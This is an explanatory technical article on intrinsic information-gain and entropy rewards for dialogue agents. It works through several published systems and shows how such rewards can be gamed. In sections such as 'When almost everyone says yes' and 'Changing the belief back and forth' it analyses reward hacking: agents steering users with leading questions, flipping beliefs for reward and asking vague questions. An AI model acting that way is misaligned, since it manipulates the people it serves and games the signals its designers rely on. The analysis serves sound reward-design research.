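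Here $p$ is the old belief about the detail in question, such as the price range, and $p'$ is the new one. Geishauser and colleagues call this quantity information gain. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it never exceeds 1 bit and is the same whether a belief moves from $p$ to $p'$ or from $p'$ to $p$.

In their example, the user has not mentioned a price, so the tracker gives "no preference mentioned" a probability of 100%. The system asks about price, and the user asks for "something cheap". The tracker now gives cheap a probability of 50%, moderate 30% and expensive 20%. The old and new beliefs don't overlap, so the reward is 1, the maximum. When the user confirms "cheap", its probability rises to 95% and the reward is 0.22.

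FeudalGain gives a reward of +1 if the divergence is at least 0.2 and −1 otherwise. The penalty discourages the system from asking for information it already has, but it also applies to some useful questions. In the running example, the teacher's belief moved from 50/50 to 90/10 when the student asked for a story. The Jensen–Shannon divergence for that change is only 0.147, so the question would have received −1.

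Unlike curiosity, this reward does not fade as the agent learns, because every new user brings preferences the system does not know. Geishauser and colleagues restrict the reward to actions that seek information. Otherwise, if a user happened to mention a price while the system was reading out an address, the system would get a reward for reading out addresses.

FeudalGain had the best reported results in 14 of 18 combinations of task and difficulty, some of which included a 30% error rate in understanding the user. The clearest benefit was faster and steadier learning. In one setting, performance levelled off after as few as 500 dialogues and hardly varied between runs. In a trial with people after only 200 training dialogues, users rated 71% of their dialogues with FeudalGain as successful, against 43% for a similar system without the new reward. The dialogues with FeudalGain were also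 shorter, averaging 6.5 turns instead of 8.1. The trial measured speed of learning rather than final performance, and in simulation the comparison system partly caught up after 4,000 dialogues.

The formula contains only the tracker's two beliefs, so the user's actual preference has no direct effect on the reward.

### Entropy over the details of a diagram

Language models let researchers apply the idea to open conversation. In *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained an agent named Nous to find out what scientific diagram a user has in mind before anyone draws it.

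Nous's picture of the user is a belief about each attribute of the diagram, such as its layout, its colours and the number of its components. The starting probabilities come from counting how often each value occurs in 1,000 published diagrams. After the user answers a question, a language model works out which attributes the answer settles, and each of these gets a probability of 1 for the value the user gave. Sun and colleagues treat the attributes as independent, so the total entropy is the sum of the entropies for the separate attributes. The reward is the fall in that total:

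$$r_t = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{settled}} H\big(P_t(V_i)\big),$$

where $P_t(V_i)$ is the belief about attribute $i$ before the answer. Suppose that four layouts are equally common, and that 95% of diagrams have a white background while the rest have a grey one. An answer that settles the layout earns 2 bits, and one that settles the background earns 0.286. The agent should therefore learn to ask first about the features that vary most.

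Sun and colleagues define information gain as the divergence of the new belief from the old, and derive the entropy formula from it. The divergence and the entropy reduction are equal on average, but can differ for individual answers. Learning the background colour earns an entropy reward of 0.286 bits whichever colour the user wants. The divergence would be 0.074 bits for white and 4.322 bits for grey, which also averages 0.286 bits when weighted by how common each colour is. An information-gain reward is therefore larger for a surprising answer, while this entropy reward depends only on how uncertain the answer was beforehand.

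To create training data, Sun and colleagues had several language models propose questions. A simulated user, called the Oracle, answered them from the full specification of a real diagram. The researchers scored every question with the formula and trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to favour questions that scored above their group's average. This required no human ratings and no separate reward model.

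On 100 new diagrams, Nous gathered an average of 120.5 bits in 20.3 turns. GPT-5, with examples in its prompt but no training for the task, gathered 93.5 bits in 22.6 turns. Because Nous was trained on this measure, the quality of the pictures is better evidence. Two image generators drew diagrams from each agent's final description, and people compared them with the originals. With one generator, the diagrams based on Nous's descriptions won 68% of their comparisons and those based on GPT-5's won 45%. With the other, the figures were 61% and 34%.

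Weighting the attributes by entropy made a large difference. A version of Nous that earned one point for every attribute, however predictable, finished in 13.6 turns but gathered only 97.1 bits. Its diagrams scored 0.63 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 0.76 for the original. Nous also worked with ten human users, who needed 17.3 turns when they started from scratch. This was fewer than the Oracle needed, because people often gave several details at once.

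The true specification affects this reward only through the Oracle's answers. The formula adds up the entropies of the attributes that an answer settles, regardless of their values, so the reward would be the same if the language model that reads the answers recorded red when the user had said blue. Sun and colleagues kept such errors rare by having the Oracle answer in fixed templates. The formula also assumes that the attributes are independent. If the number of components nearly determines the number of connections, the reward for asking about both is almost twice the information the agent gains.

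Sun and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a noisy television, using new training data from an Oracle that added irrelevant remarks to its answers. The resulting agent performed almost as well as the original, with 115.8 bits in 19.7 turns. They attribute this to a natural "immunity" in the reward, because noise cannot reduce the entropy of any attribute. This holds as long as the model that reads the answers ignores the remarks. A comment about the weather matches no attribute on the list, and an attribute that the user has already settled adds no further reward. The test did not include false answers, which would lower the entropy as much as true ones.

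### Entropy over recommended films

Most conversations do not come with a list of attributes. *Ask to Be Sure* (Bai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the uncertainty of a film-recommending agent by asking it several times for its conclusion. At any point in the conversation $C$, the agent generates five separate lists of the five films it predicts the user would most like to watch. If the lists agree, the agent is fairly certain.

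A film counts for more if it is near the top of a list, with a weight of 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.39 in fifth. Dividing each film's total weight by the sum of all the weights gives a probability $p_w$. The reward for a turn is the fall in the entropy of these probabilities:

$$H_w(C) = -\sum_{\text{films } f} p_w(f) \log_2 p_w(f), \qquad r_t = H_w(C_t) - H_w(C_{t+1}).$$

Bai and colleagues call this information gain too, although it is an entropy reward. Another version measures the fall in entropy from the current turn to the end of the conversation.

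Five identical lists have an entropy of 2.23 bits, and five lists with no film in common have 4.55. In 300 conversations between people, the average entropy fell by only 0.04 bits per turn. That is a small change to estimate from 25 film titles, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the number of lists affects the results. Individual turns could differ by much more. For one request for a comedy, a language model judge rated two possible replies almost equally interactive, at 0.9 and 0.8, but their entropy rewards were 1.728 and 0.733 bits.

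In training, Claude Sonnet 4 played the user, and Llama 3.2, a model with about 1 billion parameters, wrote two replies at each turn. The researchers continued the conversation from both and trained Llama to prefer the reply with the larger fall in entropy. For comparison, they used a reward adapted from CollabLLM, an earlier method for making assistants more interactive. That reward combines a point for recommending the correct film, the judge's rating and a small penalty for length.

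The agent had to recommend the correct film to a simulated user within five turns. On ReDial, a collection of conversations about films, the agent trained on the fall in entropy over the whole conversation succeeded in 32.8% of cases, compared with 30.0% for the agent trained with the CollabLLM reward and 25.4% for the untrained model. On the smaller INSPIRED collection, the success rate was 27.9% with the turn-by-turn entropy reward and 26.6% with the CollabLLM reward, a difference within the variation between runs.

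So a reward that does not use the correct film did at least as well as one that does. This matters because a real recommender rarely knows which film would have been best. But the correct film still influenced the training. The simulated user worked from a human conversation that contained it, and could end the dialogue when the agent recommended it. The researchers also used the CollabLLM reward when generating the pairs of replies, to choose which reply the conversation would continue from. They relabelled the pairs by entropy only afterwards.

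### Replies that change the agent's next action

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, needed neither a list of attributes nor a set of recommendations. Their reward measures how much the user's reply affects what the agent does next:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \Big[ \log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, o_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k}) \Big].$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation up to and including the agent's question, $o_t$ is the user's reply, and $y_1$ to $y_L$ are the tokens, or pieces of words, in the agent's next action. The policy $\pi$ calculates the probability of that action twice, once with the real reply and once with the placeholder $\varnothing$, which reads "No information found."

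Suppose the agent asks when the user wants to fly, the user says 14 May, and the agent searches for flights on that date. The search is very likely given the reply, but much less likely given the placeholder, which doesn't contain the date. The reward for the question is this difference. A question whose answer didn't affect the search would get a reward close to zero.

Kong and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The proof compares the real reply with an average over every reply the user might have given. Training uses the placeholder instead of that average, so the equality is only approximate. They also prove that an agent cannot succeed reliably without a minimum amount of this information. For instance, it needs at least 3 bits to identify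 one of eight equally likely intentions without error. Having enough information does not guarantee success, since a reply can also change the agent's next action for the worse.

The information reward addresses a weakness of the training method. For each task, the agent holds five conversations and learns from the differences in their results, so it has nothing to learn from if all five fail. Early in training, such ties affected between 31% and 42% of the groups of five on two of the three benchmarks, and more than three-quarters on the third. Even then, the reward distinguishes a conversation in which the agent found out the travel date from one in which it did not. A gate gives the reward the most weight when the five results are equal and less as they diverge.

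Kong and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with GPT-4o-mini as the user simulator. The tasks included trip planning, customer service and programming. In the programming task, the agent questions a user about a Python function and then writes it. The Qwen2.5 agent's code passed every hidden test in 42.6% of cases, compared with 35.2% for the best rival method. The average over all 13 measures was 0.455, compared with 0.410 for the best rival.

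Those gains depended on the task reward. When Kong and colleagues trained on the information reward alone, the Qwen2.5 agent averaged 0.312, only a little above the untrained model's 0.267. The Qwen3 agent averaged 0.319, slightly below its 0.326 before training. The correct answer influences training only through the task reward, because the information term uses only the agent's own probabilities.

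### Vague questions as a noisy television

An agent might learn to exploit this reward by asking broad questions that draw long replies. The answer to "Could you tell me more?" can greatly change the agent's next message without supplying anything the task requires. To test for this, Kong and colleagues compared targeted questions, which ask for a specific detail such as an order number, with generic open ones. They also trained an agent without the gate, so the information reward kept the same weight throughout.

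| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top-earning 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top-earning 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward, targeted | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward, generic | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Advantage of targeted questions at equal length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
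| Average number of turns | 10.4 | 13.5 |

With the gate, targeted questions earned more reward than generic ones, and comparing only responses of similar length roughly doubled the gap, from 0.156 to 0.319. Differences in length had therefore favored the generic questions. Without the gate, generic questions earned slightly more than targeted ones, even among responses of similar length, so longer responses do not explain their advantage. Kong and colleagues give no margin of error for this small difference.

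The information reward has the same formula in both columns, but it shaped the agent to different degrees. The reward depends on the agent's own reactions, so if the agent learns to build its next message around whatever the user says, almost any reply will count as informative. The task reward and the gate, not the information reward itself, protect against this.

Generic questions are the closest equivalent in dialogue to the television whose channel the maze agent could change at will. A dialogue agent can always ask an open question, and it cannot predict the reply. The maze agent earned reward because each new channel was unpredictable, while the dialogue agent earns reward because its next message depends on the reply. Either agent can repeat its action indefinitely without learning anything that helps with the task.

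The reward doesn't run out because the agent's next action is a new unknown in every turn. Suppose a user names one of eight topics at random each turn, and the agent always repeats the topic. The user's reply and the agent's next action then share 3 bits of information every turn, which is as much as a learner choosing among eight fixed models can expect to gain in total.

Unlike static, a long reply to an open question sometimes contains exactly what the agent needs, and good tutors and advisers often begin with such a question. Kong and colleagues sorted questions by whether they named a detail that the task required. This works for order numbers but would be harder for the kind of lessons a student likes.

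### What the agent can earn by talking longer

The five rewards differ in how much an agent can collect by prolonging a conversation:

| Reward | What it measures | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Wesselmann | Error in predicting the next dialogue state | None |
| Geishauser and colleagues | Change in the belief about one detail | None, if the belief keeps changing |
| Sun and colleagues | Entropy of the attributes that an answer settles | The entropy at the start |
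| Bai and colleagues | Fall in entropy over recommended films | 2.32 bits |
| Kong and colleagues | Effect of the reply on the agent's next action | None |

The total entropy reward is limited because the agent loses reward when entropy rises, so it gains no net reward from raising entropy and lowering it again. (In the diagram task, entropy never rises, because the agent treats every settled attribute as final.) The other rewards need something else to end the conversation, such as a penalty per turn, a maximum length or a gate.

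All five give the agent credit turn by turn, and the three recent systems improved on strong alternatives. None of the formulas needs a label for the user's true preference, though some related methods do use the true answer, rewarding the agent as its belief in that answer grows.

All three recent experiments still used the true answer elsewhere. The Oracle read its answers from the real diagram's specification, the simulated film fan worked from a conversation that contained the correct film, and InfoPO's task reward depended on whether the agent completed the task. In the first two, the agent usually became more certain because of truthful replies, so rewarding certainty usually rewarded correctness as well.

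## How a reward for certainty can pay for a wrong belief

An agent also receives an entropy reward when it becomes certain of something false. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, describe this problem in a system that answers questions by searching for documents. They estimate the system's belief by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. A document that moves nearly all the answers into one wrong group lowers the entropy, so the agent would receive a reward for becoming confident in a wrong answer.

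A dialogue agent has more influence over its evidence than a search agent, because what it says affects what the user says back. The argument that training will exploit this has four premises:

1. The entropy of a belief does not depend on which user type is the true one.
2. The policy writes about half of the transcript that the user model reads.
3. The user model does not discount leading questions, so it treats mere agreement as a stated preference.
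4. One user type is easier to induce than the others.

If all four conditions hold, a policy can get more reward by steering every user towards the easy type than by finding out what each user prefers.

### Certainty about either type pays the same

A 90/10 belief in favour of stories has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and so does a 90/10 belief in favour of hands-on work. Starting from 50/50, the teacher earns 0.531 bits for reaching either one. Swapping the labels of the types never changes the entropy, because the formula adds the same terms in a different order. The formula for the divergence doesn't include the true type $u^*$ either.

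The entropy reward does not depend on the truth, but this would be harmless if the beliefs were calibrated. The reward would then have the same average value as the gain in the log probability of the true type, which does depend on the truth.

To prove this, let $b$ be the belief before a reply and $b_y$ the belief after the reply $y$. The gain is $\log_2 b_y(u^*) - \log_2 b(u^*)$, which is positive if the reply made the true type more probable. Calibration means that among all conversations that have reached this point and continued with reply $y$, a fraction $b_y(u)$ involve a user of type $u$. The average gain over those conversations is therefore

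$$\sum_u b_y(u) \log_2 \frac{b_y(u)}{b(u)} = D_{\text{KL}}(b_y \,\|\, b).$$

So the expected gain equals the divergence for every possible reply. To bring in the entropy, split the divergence into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(b_y \,\|\, b) = -\sum_u b_y(u) \log_2 b(u) \;-\; H(b_y).$$

Now average over the replies, weighting each by its probability. The groups of users who give the various replies together make up all the users at this point, so the average of $b_y(u)$ is $b(u)$, and the first part averages to $H(b)$. This gives

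$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{b_y(u^*)}{b(u^*)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(b_y \,\|\, b)\big] = H(b) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(b_y)\big].$$

If the beliefs stay calibrated whatever the policy does, a policy that maximises one of these rewards also maximises the other two. The designer could then use the entropy reward without knowing anyone's true type.

The proof breaks where it replaces the real mix of users with the belief. If the users who give reply $y$ are really of type $u$ in a fraction $q(u)$ of cases, the average gain is

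$$\sum_u q(u) \log_2 \frac{b_y(u)}{b(u)} = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, b) - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, b_y).$$

This is negative whenever the old belief was closer to the real mix than the new one. The divergence of the new belief from the old can't be negative, so it rewards the change anyway.

Hu and colleagues prove that the expected fall in entropy is never negative for an agent that updates its belief correctly. They add that language models are not perfect Bayesians and that a misleading document can raise the entropy, which makes the reward negative, and they welcome this as a penalty. However, the penalty applies only when the document makes the model less certain. A document that makes the model more certain of something false lowers the entropy and earns a reward.

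### The policy's half of the transcript

In Bayes' rule, the teacher's message affects only how likely each type of student is to give each reply, and is not itself evidence about the student. A user model that reads the whole transcript does not automatically treat the teacher's messages differently from the student's replies. If the teacher says, "Since you enjoy experiments, let's grow some cress," a language model may treat the sentence as evidence that the student enjoys experiments, even before the student has answered.

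A designer could hide the teacher's lines from the user model. This would stop the teacher from describing the student to the model directly, but a bare "yes" would be meaningless without the question, and the teacher would still choose which question the student says yes to. It might be better to run the user model once after the teacher's message and again after the student's reply, and reward only the change between the two. An honest teacher would lose no reward, because a correct belief does not change when the teacher speaks. The teacher could no longer earn a reward with its own assertions, but it could still earn one with leading questions, because they take effect through the student's reply.

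Some systems have no separate user model and take the belief from the policy itself, as Hu and colleagues do by sampling the policy's answers. Training can then make the belief more certain just by making the answers less varied, and a reward for low entropy would reinforce that. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the more training concentrated a model's probability on fewer words, the worse the model's calibration was. This finding concerns a model's choice of words, not its beliefs about users, but it is a reason not to assume that a model becomes more accurate as it becomes more certain.

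### When almost everyone says yes

Suppose the teacher opens with, "Shall we learn about photosynthesis by doing an experiment?" Every hands-on student agrees. So do 90% of the students who prefer stories, perhaps because refusing a teacher feels rude. After a yes, the probability that the student prefers hands-on work should be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.526.$$

The belief has hardly moved from 0.5, because agreement is nearly as common among students who prefer stories. Only a refusal is informative, since no hands-on student refuses. A naive user model would treat the yes as an unprompted request for an experiment and move to 0.9. We assume it would treat a refusal as equally strong evidence for stories and move to 0.1.

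Before a correct Bayesian asks a question, the probability-weighted average of the beliefs it might hold afterwards equals its current belief. Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that if weak evidence in one direction is very likely, strong evidence in the other direction must be possible but unlikely. The correct belief satisfies this rule. The student agrees with probability 0.95, which moves the belief to 0.526, and refuses with probability 0.05, which moves it to zero, so the average is 0.5. The naive user model breaks the rule, because its average is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The teacher can therefore predict, before the student answers, that the question will push the belief towards hands-on work.

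| After the leading question | Correct belief | Naive user model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of hands-on after a yes | 0.526 | 0.9 |
| Probability of hands-on after a no | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average probability of hands-on | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Average fall in entropy (bits) | 0.052 | 0.531 |
| Average divergence (bits) | 0.052 | 0.531 |
| Average gain in log probability of the truth (bits) | 0.052 | −0.578 |

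The three rewards match when the belief is correct, as the proof requires. With the naive user model, the policy earns 0.531 bits from every student, whatever the student answers, while its belief about the true type becomes less accurate on average. The user model assigns 90% probability to one type for each student who says yes, but that type is correct for only 52.6% of them.

The error can also reverse the ranking of questions. In the earlier example, the teacher asked how the student would like to approach the topic, and 45% of story lovers and 5% of hands-on students asked for a story. Suppose requests for an experiment follow the reverse pattern and everyone else says they don't mind. Half of the students then give an answer that moves the belief to 90/10 one way or the other, so the average reward for this open question is 0.266 bits. The reward for the leading question is about a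 fifth of that with correct updating, but twice that with the naive user model. Training on the naive model's reward would therefore teach the agent to ask the leading question instead of the more informative open one.

A good user model might avoid this mistake. Language models are trained on plenty of text about leading questions and might discount the answers without instruction. A designer could also train the user model on conversations with students of known type, where it could learn that a polite yes is weak evidence. But what it learns depends on the policy that produced those conversations. If that policy rarely asked leading questions, most of the agreement in the data would be sincere, and the user model would overrate agreement once the policy began asking them more often.

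Indirect evidence suggests that a language model playing the student in training agrees too easily. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health conversations with chatbots, warns that leading questions can prompt a model to agree with a flawed idea. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which several families of models repeated users' false claims 63.7% of the time on average. Those models were assistants, not students, but *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points to evidence that simulated users inherit the same tendency. It compared simulated shoppers with real purchase records and found that the simulators could not reproduce the declining willingness of the particular shoppers who had actually lost interest. A student who loves stories may similarly lose interest halfway through an unwanted experiment.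 If the simulator keeps cooperating, the agent won't see the signs that would have corrected its belief.

These results concern the student's replies, not how a user model interprets them. Researchers can check the interpretation directly where exact probabilities are available. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a language model asks questions to work out hidden facts, such as the 24 bits that describe three circuits. The evaluator uses the questions and answers to maintain a reference belief, which is never shown to the model. Free conversation has no such reference, but the rule about averages still provides a weaker test. If half of the simulated students prefer hands-on work, the average probability assigned to that preference should stay at 0.5 in every turn. An average of 0.86 would reveal a fault without anyone checking any student's type. Passing the test would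 prove less, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

A poor user model can also keep good questions from being rewarded. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) kept an agent's questions fixed and replaced its way of updating its belief with a stronger one, such as a hand-written rule. Task reward was then much more closely linked to how informative the questions were. With the agent's own updates, even very informative questions brought little reward, because the agent did not incorporate the answers into its belief. In training, the agent's reward rose while its questions often failed to improve or got worse. An agent with a poor user model may therefore drop open questions both because it gains too little from the answers and because leading questions bring too much reward.

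### Why every student gets the same push

Leading questions would earn reward even if both types were equally easy to induce. In that case, the policy might propose experiments to some students and stories to others, largely regardless of what they wanted. A difference in how easy the types are to induce explains why the policy would settle on the same proposal for everyone.

The difference in how often students agree need not be large. Suppose that every story lover would agree to a story, but only 60% of hands-on students would, and that a student who doesn't agree gives a vague answer that leaves the belief at 50/50. Proposing an experiment then earns 0.531 bits from 95% of students, or 0.504 on average. Proposing a story earns 0.531 bits from 80%, or 0.425 on average. A policy that makes only one proposal therefore earns more by offering everyone an experiment. The difference might come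 from the simulated students, from a user model that already leans towards one type, or from the topic, since photosynthesis lends itself to experiments.

A policy that knew each student's type could do better still by proposing what the student already prefers, earning 0.531 bits from everyone. This gives the entropy reward some connection to the truth, but the advantage over proposing experiments to all is only 0.027 bits. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.531 bits loses the same amount by arriving one turn later, so spending even one unrewarded turn to find out the student's type would not increase the total reward. If story lovers refused experiments more often, finding out their type could become worthwhile, so the argument works best with agreeable users.

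The extrinsic reward might also discourage steering, since a lesson that ignores the student's wishes should score badly. That depends on the reward's weight and on whether the model that judges the lesson is given the student's wishes. Without them, the judge could give full marks to a well-run experiment that bored the student.

Wan and colleagues found that policies trained with entropy rewards did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. They explain this controlling behaviour as the policy steering the user model towards classifying the student as one particular type. The pattern fits the argument, but it alone does not show whether that type was easier because of the user model or the simulated student.

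### A student who is not on the list

A belief can also become certain and wrong without any leading questions. Bayes' rule divides the probability among the types on the list, so if the true type is missing, the belief tends to settle on the listed type that behaves most like the true one.

One student in the Education Dialogue dataset wanted a class discussion. Suppose the teacher's list contains only stories and hands-on work, and each remark the student makes is a request either to do something or to hear something. Hands-on students ask to do something in 80% of their remarks, story lovers in 20%, and students who prefer discussion in 60%. After ten turns, a typical discussion student has asked to do something six times and to hear something four times. The odds in favour of hands-on work are then

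$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{6} \left(\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right)^{4} = 16,$$

or 94%. The entropy has fallen by 0.677 bits, more than the teacher earned when a student openly asked for a story. After 20 turns in the same proportions, the belief in hands-on work would be 99.6%.

A discussion student resembles one listed type more than the other, so the belief settles on that type, and more conversation only strengthens it. The fair coin, by contrast, kept the learner's belief moving between two biased alternatives.

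Adding "neither" to the list would help if the user model chose it when it applied. For a strict Bayesian update, the designer would have to specify how students of no particular type tend to talk. A language model can answer "neither" without such a specification, but the entropy reward doesn't favour useful answers. If the user model is certain that the student prefers neither stories nor hands-on work, the entropy is zero and the reward is given in full, even though the teacher still doesn't know how to teach the student.

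### Changing the belief back and forth

An information-gain reward can be exploited in a further way, because it pays for changes in either direction. Suppose the teacher proposes an experiment, the student agrees, and the belief moves to 90/10 in favour of hands-on work. In the next turn the teacher proposes a story, the student agrees again, and the belief moves to 10/90. The divergence is

$$0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 2.54 \text{ bits}.$$

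Flipping the belief back earns the same reward. In a ten-turn lesson, the opening move and nine flips would earn 23.4 bits before discounting. A teacher with calibrated beliefs could expect to earn at most 1 bit over the lesson, the entropy of its initial beliefs.

A calibrated belief can't flip like this very often. If it gives hands-on work a probability of 0.9, the probability after the next reply, averaged over the possible replies, must also be 0.9. A fall to 0.1 can then happen at most one time in nine, even if every other reply raises the probability to 1. A teacher that can produce the flip at will must therefore have a miscalibrated user model.

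The student also has to accept both proposals, and a simulated student might well do so. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* mentions an experiment in which models abandoned their own first answer for the user's 58.2% of the time overall. A user model that reads the whole transcript could treat the two agreements as cancelling out and move its belief from 90/10 back to 50/50 instead of to 10/90. Even then, the reward for that move would be 0.737 bits, and a third proposal could add another 0.531 bits by moving the belief to 90/10 again.

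An entropy reward totals zero when a belief flips from 90/10 to 10/90, even if it passes through 50/50, because the two beliefs have the same entropy. This no longer holds if the designer rewards every fall in entropy but ignores the rises. *ERR+* (2026), a method that rewards falls in entropy while a language model reasons through a problem, considers whether the model might raise its entropy in order to lower it again. There was no sign of this during training. The ratio of upward movement to rewarded falls stayed close to 1, and the entropy changed direction less and less often. But *ERR+* rewards the falls only when the reasoning leads to a correct answer, a check that is missing when a dialogue agent's reward does not depend on the user's true type.

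### The television and the dark room

Unlike an agent in front of a noisy television, which never settles, an agent with false certainty settles too soon. Once its belief is at 90/10, it can gain at most another 0.469 bits from a fall in entropy, and an honest question could reduce its total reward. If the teacher has misread a story lover and finally asks what they would enjoy, an answer that moves the belief back to 50/50 gives a reward of −0.531 bits, which penalizes the agent for discovering its mistake. If the reward depends on how low the entropy is in each turn, the agent has an even stronger incentive to become certain as early as possible, because it is rewarded for every turn in which it is certain.

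Confidence can also affect how an agent plans. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) weighs asking a question against acting on its best guess. To save computation, it estimates the chance that the user will correct it as 1 minus the highest probability in its belief. This estimate is reasonable if the belief is calibrated. But after a yes to the leading question, a naive teacher using it would expect corrections from 10% of students, although 47% would rather have had a story.

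Settling too soon resembles the dark-room problem, a puzzle about agents that try to avoid surprise. It comes from a debate over the free-energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston that living things act to keep their long-run surprise low. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) take up the critics' question of why animals don't find a dark, unchanging room and stay there.

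Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, describe the dark room and the noisy television as opposite failures. An agent that avoids surprise may have no reason to learn anything if its surroundings are already predictable. They show that when an agent instead maximises the entropy of everything it observes, the share of its time that it spends in a place grows exponentially with the randomness of what it sees there. Their remedy has two policies take turns controlling one agent, with one looking for surprising situations and the other trying to return to predictable ones.

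Defenders of the free-energy principle reply that surprise always depends on a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) says that an animal has expectations, some of them from natural selection, such as not going hungry. Under those expectations, starving in the dark would be very surprising, however easy the darkness is to predict. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives the same answer to a more recent version of the objection, by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, and adds that the models differ between species and individuals.

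That reply works only if the agent has expectations that it cannot rewrite. For a dialogue agent, the known mix of students could provide one. If half of them prefer stories, the agent should find it very surprising to conclude that 95% prefer hands-on work. But an entropy reward is calculated for one belief at a time and does not penalize an implausible overall result, so it gives the agent no incentive to leave its dark room.

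The comparison is limited because an agent in a dark room predicts its surroundings correctly, while the misled teacher is wrong about its student. *SMiRL* (2019), a method for training agents to minimise surprise, offers a closer parallel. Its agents receive more reward for situations that resemble what they have already experienced in the same episode. They learn to seek likely situations, and also ones that will change their model so that later situations seem more likely. A leading question similarly changes the belief on which the reward depends. More broadly, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that any AI agent that maximises an internal reward has its own dark room, namely whatever state gives it the most reward.

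Flipping is more like the television with a remote control, because the agent can repeat it for endless reward without learning anything. Unlike flipping, though, static keeps its high surprisal while the divergence it causes, which *Novelty or Surprise?* calls Bayesian surprise, fades. When the agent flips an agreeable student's answer, each yes causes a large divergence but has low surprisal, because the teacher can predict it. An agent rewarded for prediction errors would therefore have little reason to keep flipping.

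Wan and colleagues call the failures they report reward hacking, in which a policy exploits weaknesses in the reward model or the user model to earn rewards for undesirable behaviour. They do not present these failures as a noisy-TV problem, and the analogy fits the flipping of beliefs better than the controlling behaviour they observed.

Estimating and subtracting the noise would not help with false certainty, because a student who reliably says yes produces hardly any noise. Replacing prediction error with information gain, the classic solution to the noisy-TV problem, lets the agent gain reward by flipping if the user model is naive. Rewarding the net fall in entropy removes that incentive, but the agent still receives 0.531 bits of reward for the leading question.

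## Rewarding belief in the true user type

The entropy reward for a leading question is 0.531 bits whatever the student prefers, because the formula doesn't include the student's preference. In training, however, the designer often knows the preference, since the user simulator's instructions state it. An accuracy-based intrinsic reward uses this knowledge through $b_t(u^*)$, the probability that the belief assigns to the true user type. The policy never receives $u^*$, so it still has to learn what the student likes through conversation.

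### Three accuracy-based rewards

Wan and colleagues define three rewards of this kind. Their accuracy reward is the probability of the true type after the student's reply, minus the probability that a uniform guess would give it:

$$r_t = b_{t+1}(u^*) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{U}|$ is the number of user types. Differential accuracy is the change in the probability over one turn, and differential log accuracy is the change in its logarithm:

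$$r_t = b_{t+1}(u^*) - b_t(u^*), \qquad r_t = \log b_{t+1}(u^*) - \log b_t(u^*).$$

Suppose the belief moves from 50/50 to 90/10 in favour of the right type. The probability of the true type rises by 0.4, and its base-2 logarithm rises by 0.848. If the belief instead moves to 90/10 in favour of the wrong type, the probability falls by 0.4 and the logarithm falls by 2.322. If the two types are equally common, a teacher that steers every student towards hands-on work matches the type of half of them. Its average reward is therefore zero under differential accuracy and −0.737 bits under differential log accuracy.

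The earlier examples, with the same naive user model, give these average rewards:

| | Fall in entropy (bits) | Change in $b(u^*)$ | Change in $\log_2 b(u^*)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every student steered to one type | 0.531 | 0 | −0.737 |
| Leading question that 10% of story lovers refuse | 0.531 | 0.04 | −0.578 |
| Open question that half the students answer clearly | 0.266 | 0.16 | 0.266 |

Both accuracy-based rewards favour the open question over the leading one, reversing the entropy reward's ranking. The naive user model still assigns 90/10 probabilities after a polite yes, but the policy no longer gains by exploiting this mistake.

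These rewards also encourage the teacher to correct its mistakes. If it has misread a story lover and an honest question brings its belief from 90/10 for the wrong type back to 50/50, the entropy reward is −0.531 bits, but differential accuracy gives 0.4 and differential log accuracy gives 2.322 bits. Flipping the belief back and forth adds no net reward under either differential version, because each fall cancels the rise before it. The non-differential accuracy reward, however, gives the teacher another 0.4 for every turn in which the belief stays at 90/10 for the right type, so the teacher can collect more reward by prolonging the lesson.

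### Proper scoring rules

The reward can be the probability the agent assigns to the true user type, or the logarithm of that probability. Both rise as the probability rises, but they encourage different amounts of confidence.

Suppose the conversation so far makes it 60% likely that the student prefers hands-on work. A user model that honestly reports 60/40 gives the true type a probability of 0.6 in 60% of such cases and 0.4 in the rest, so its average score is

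$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52.$$

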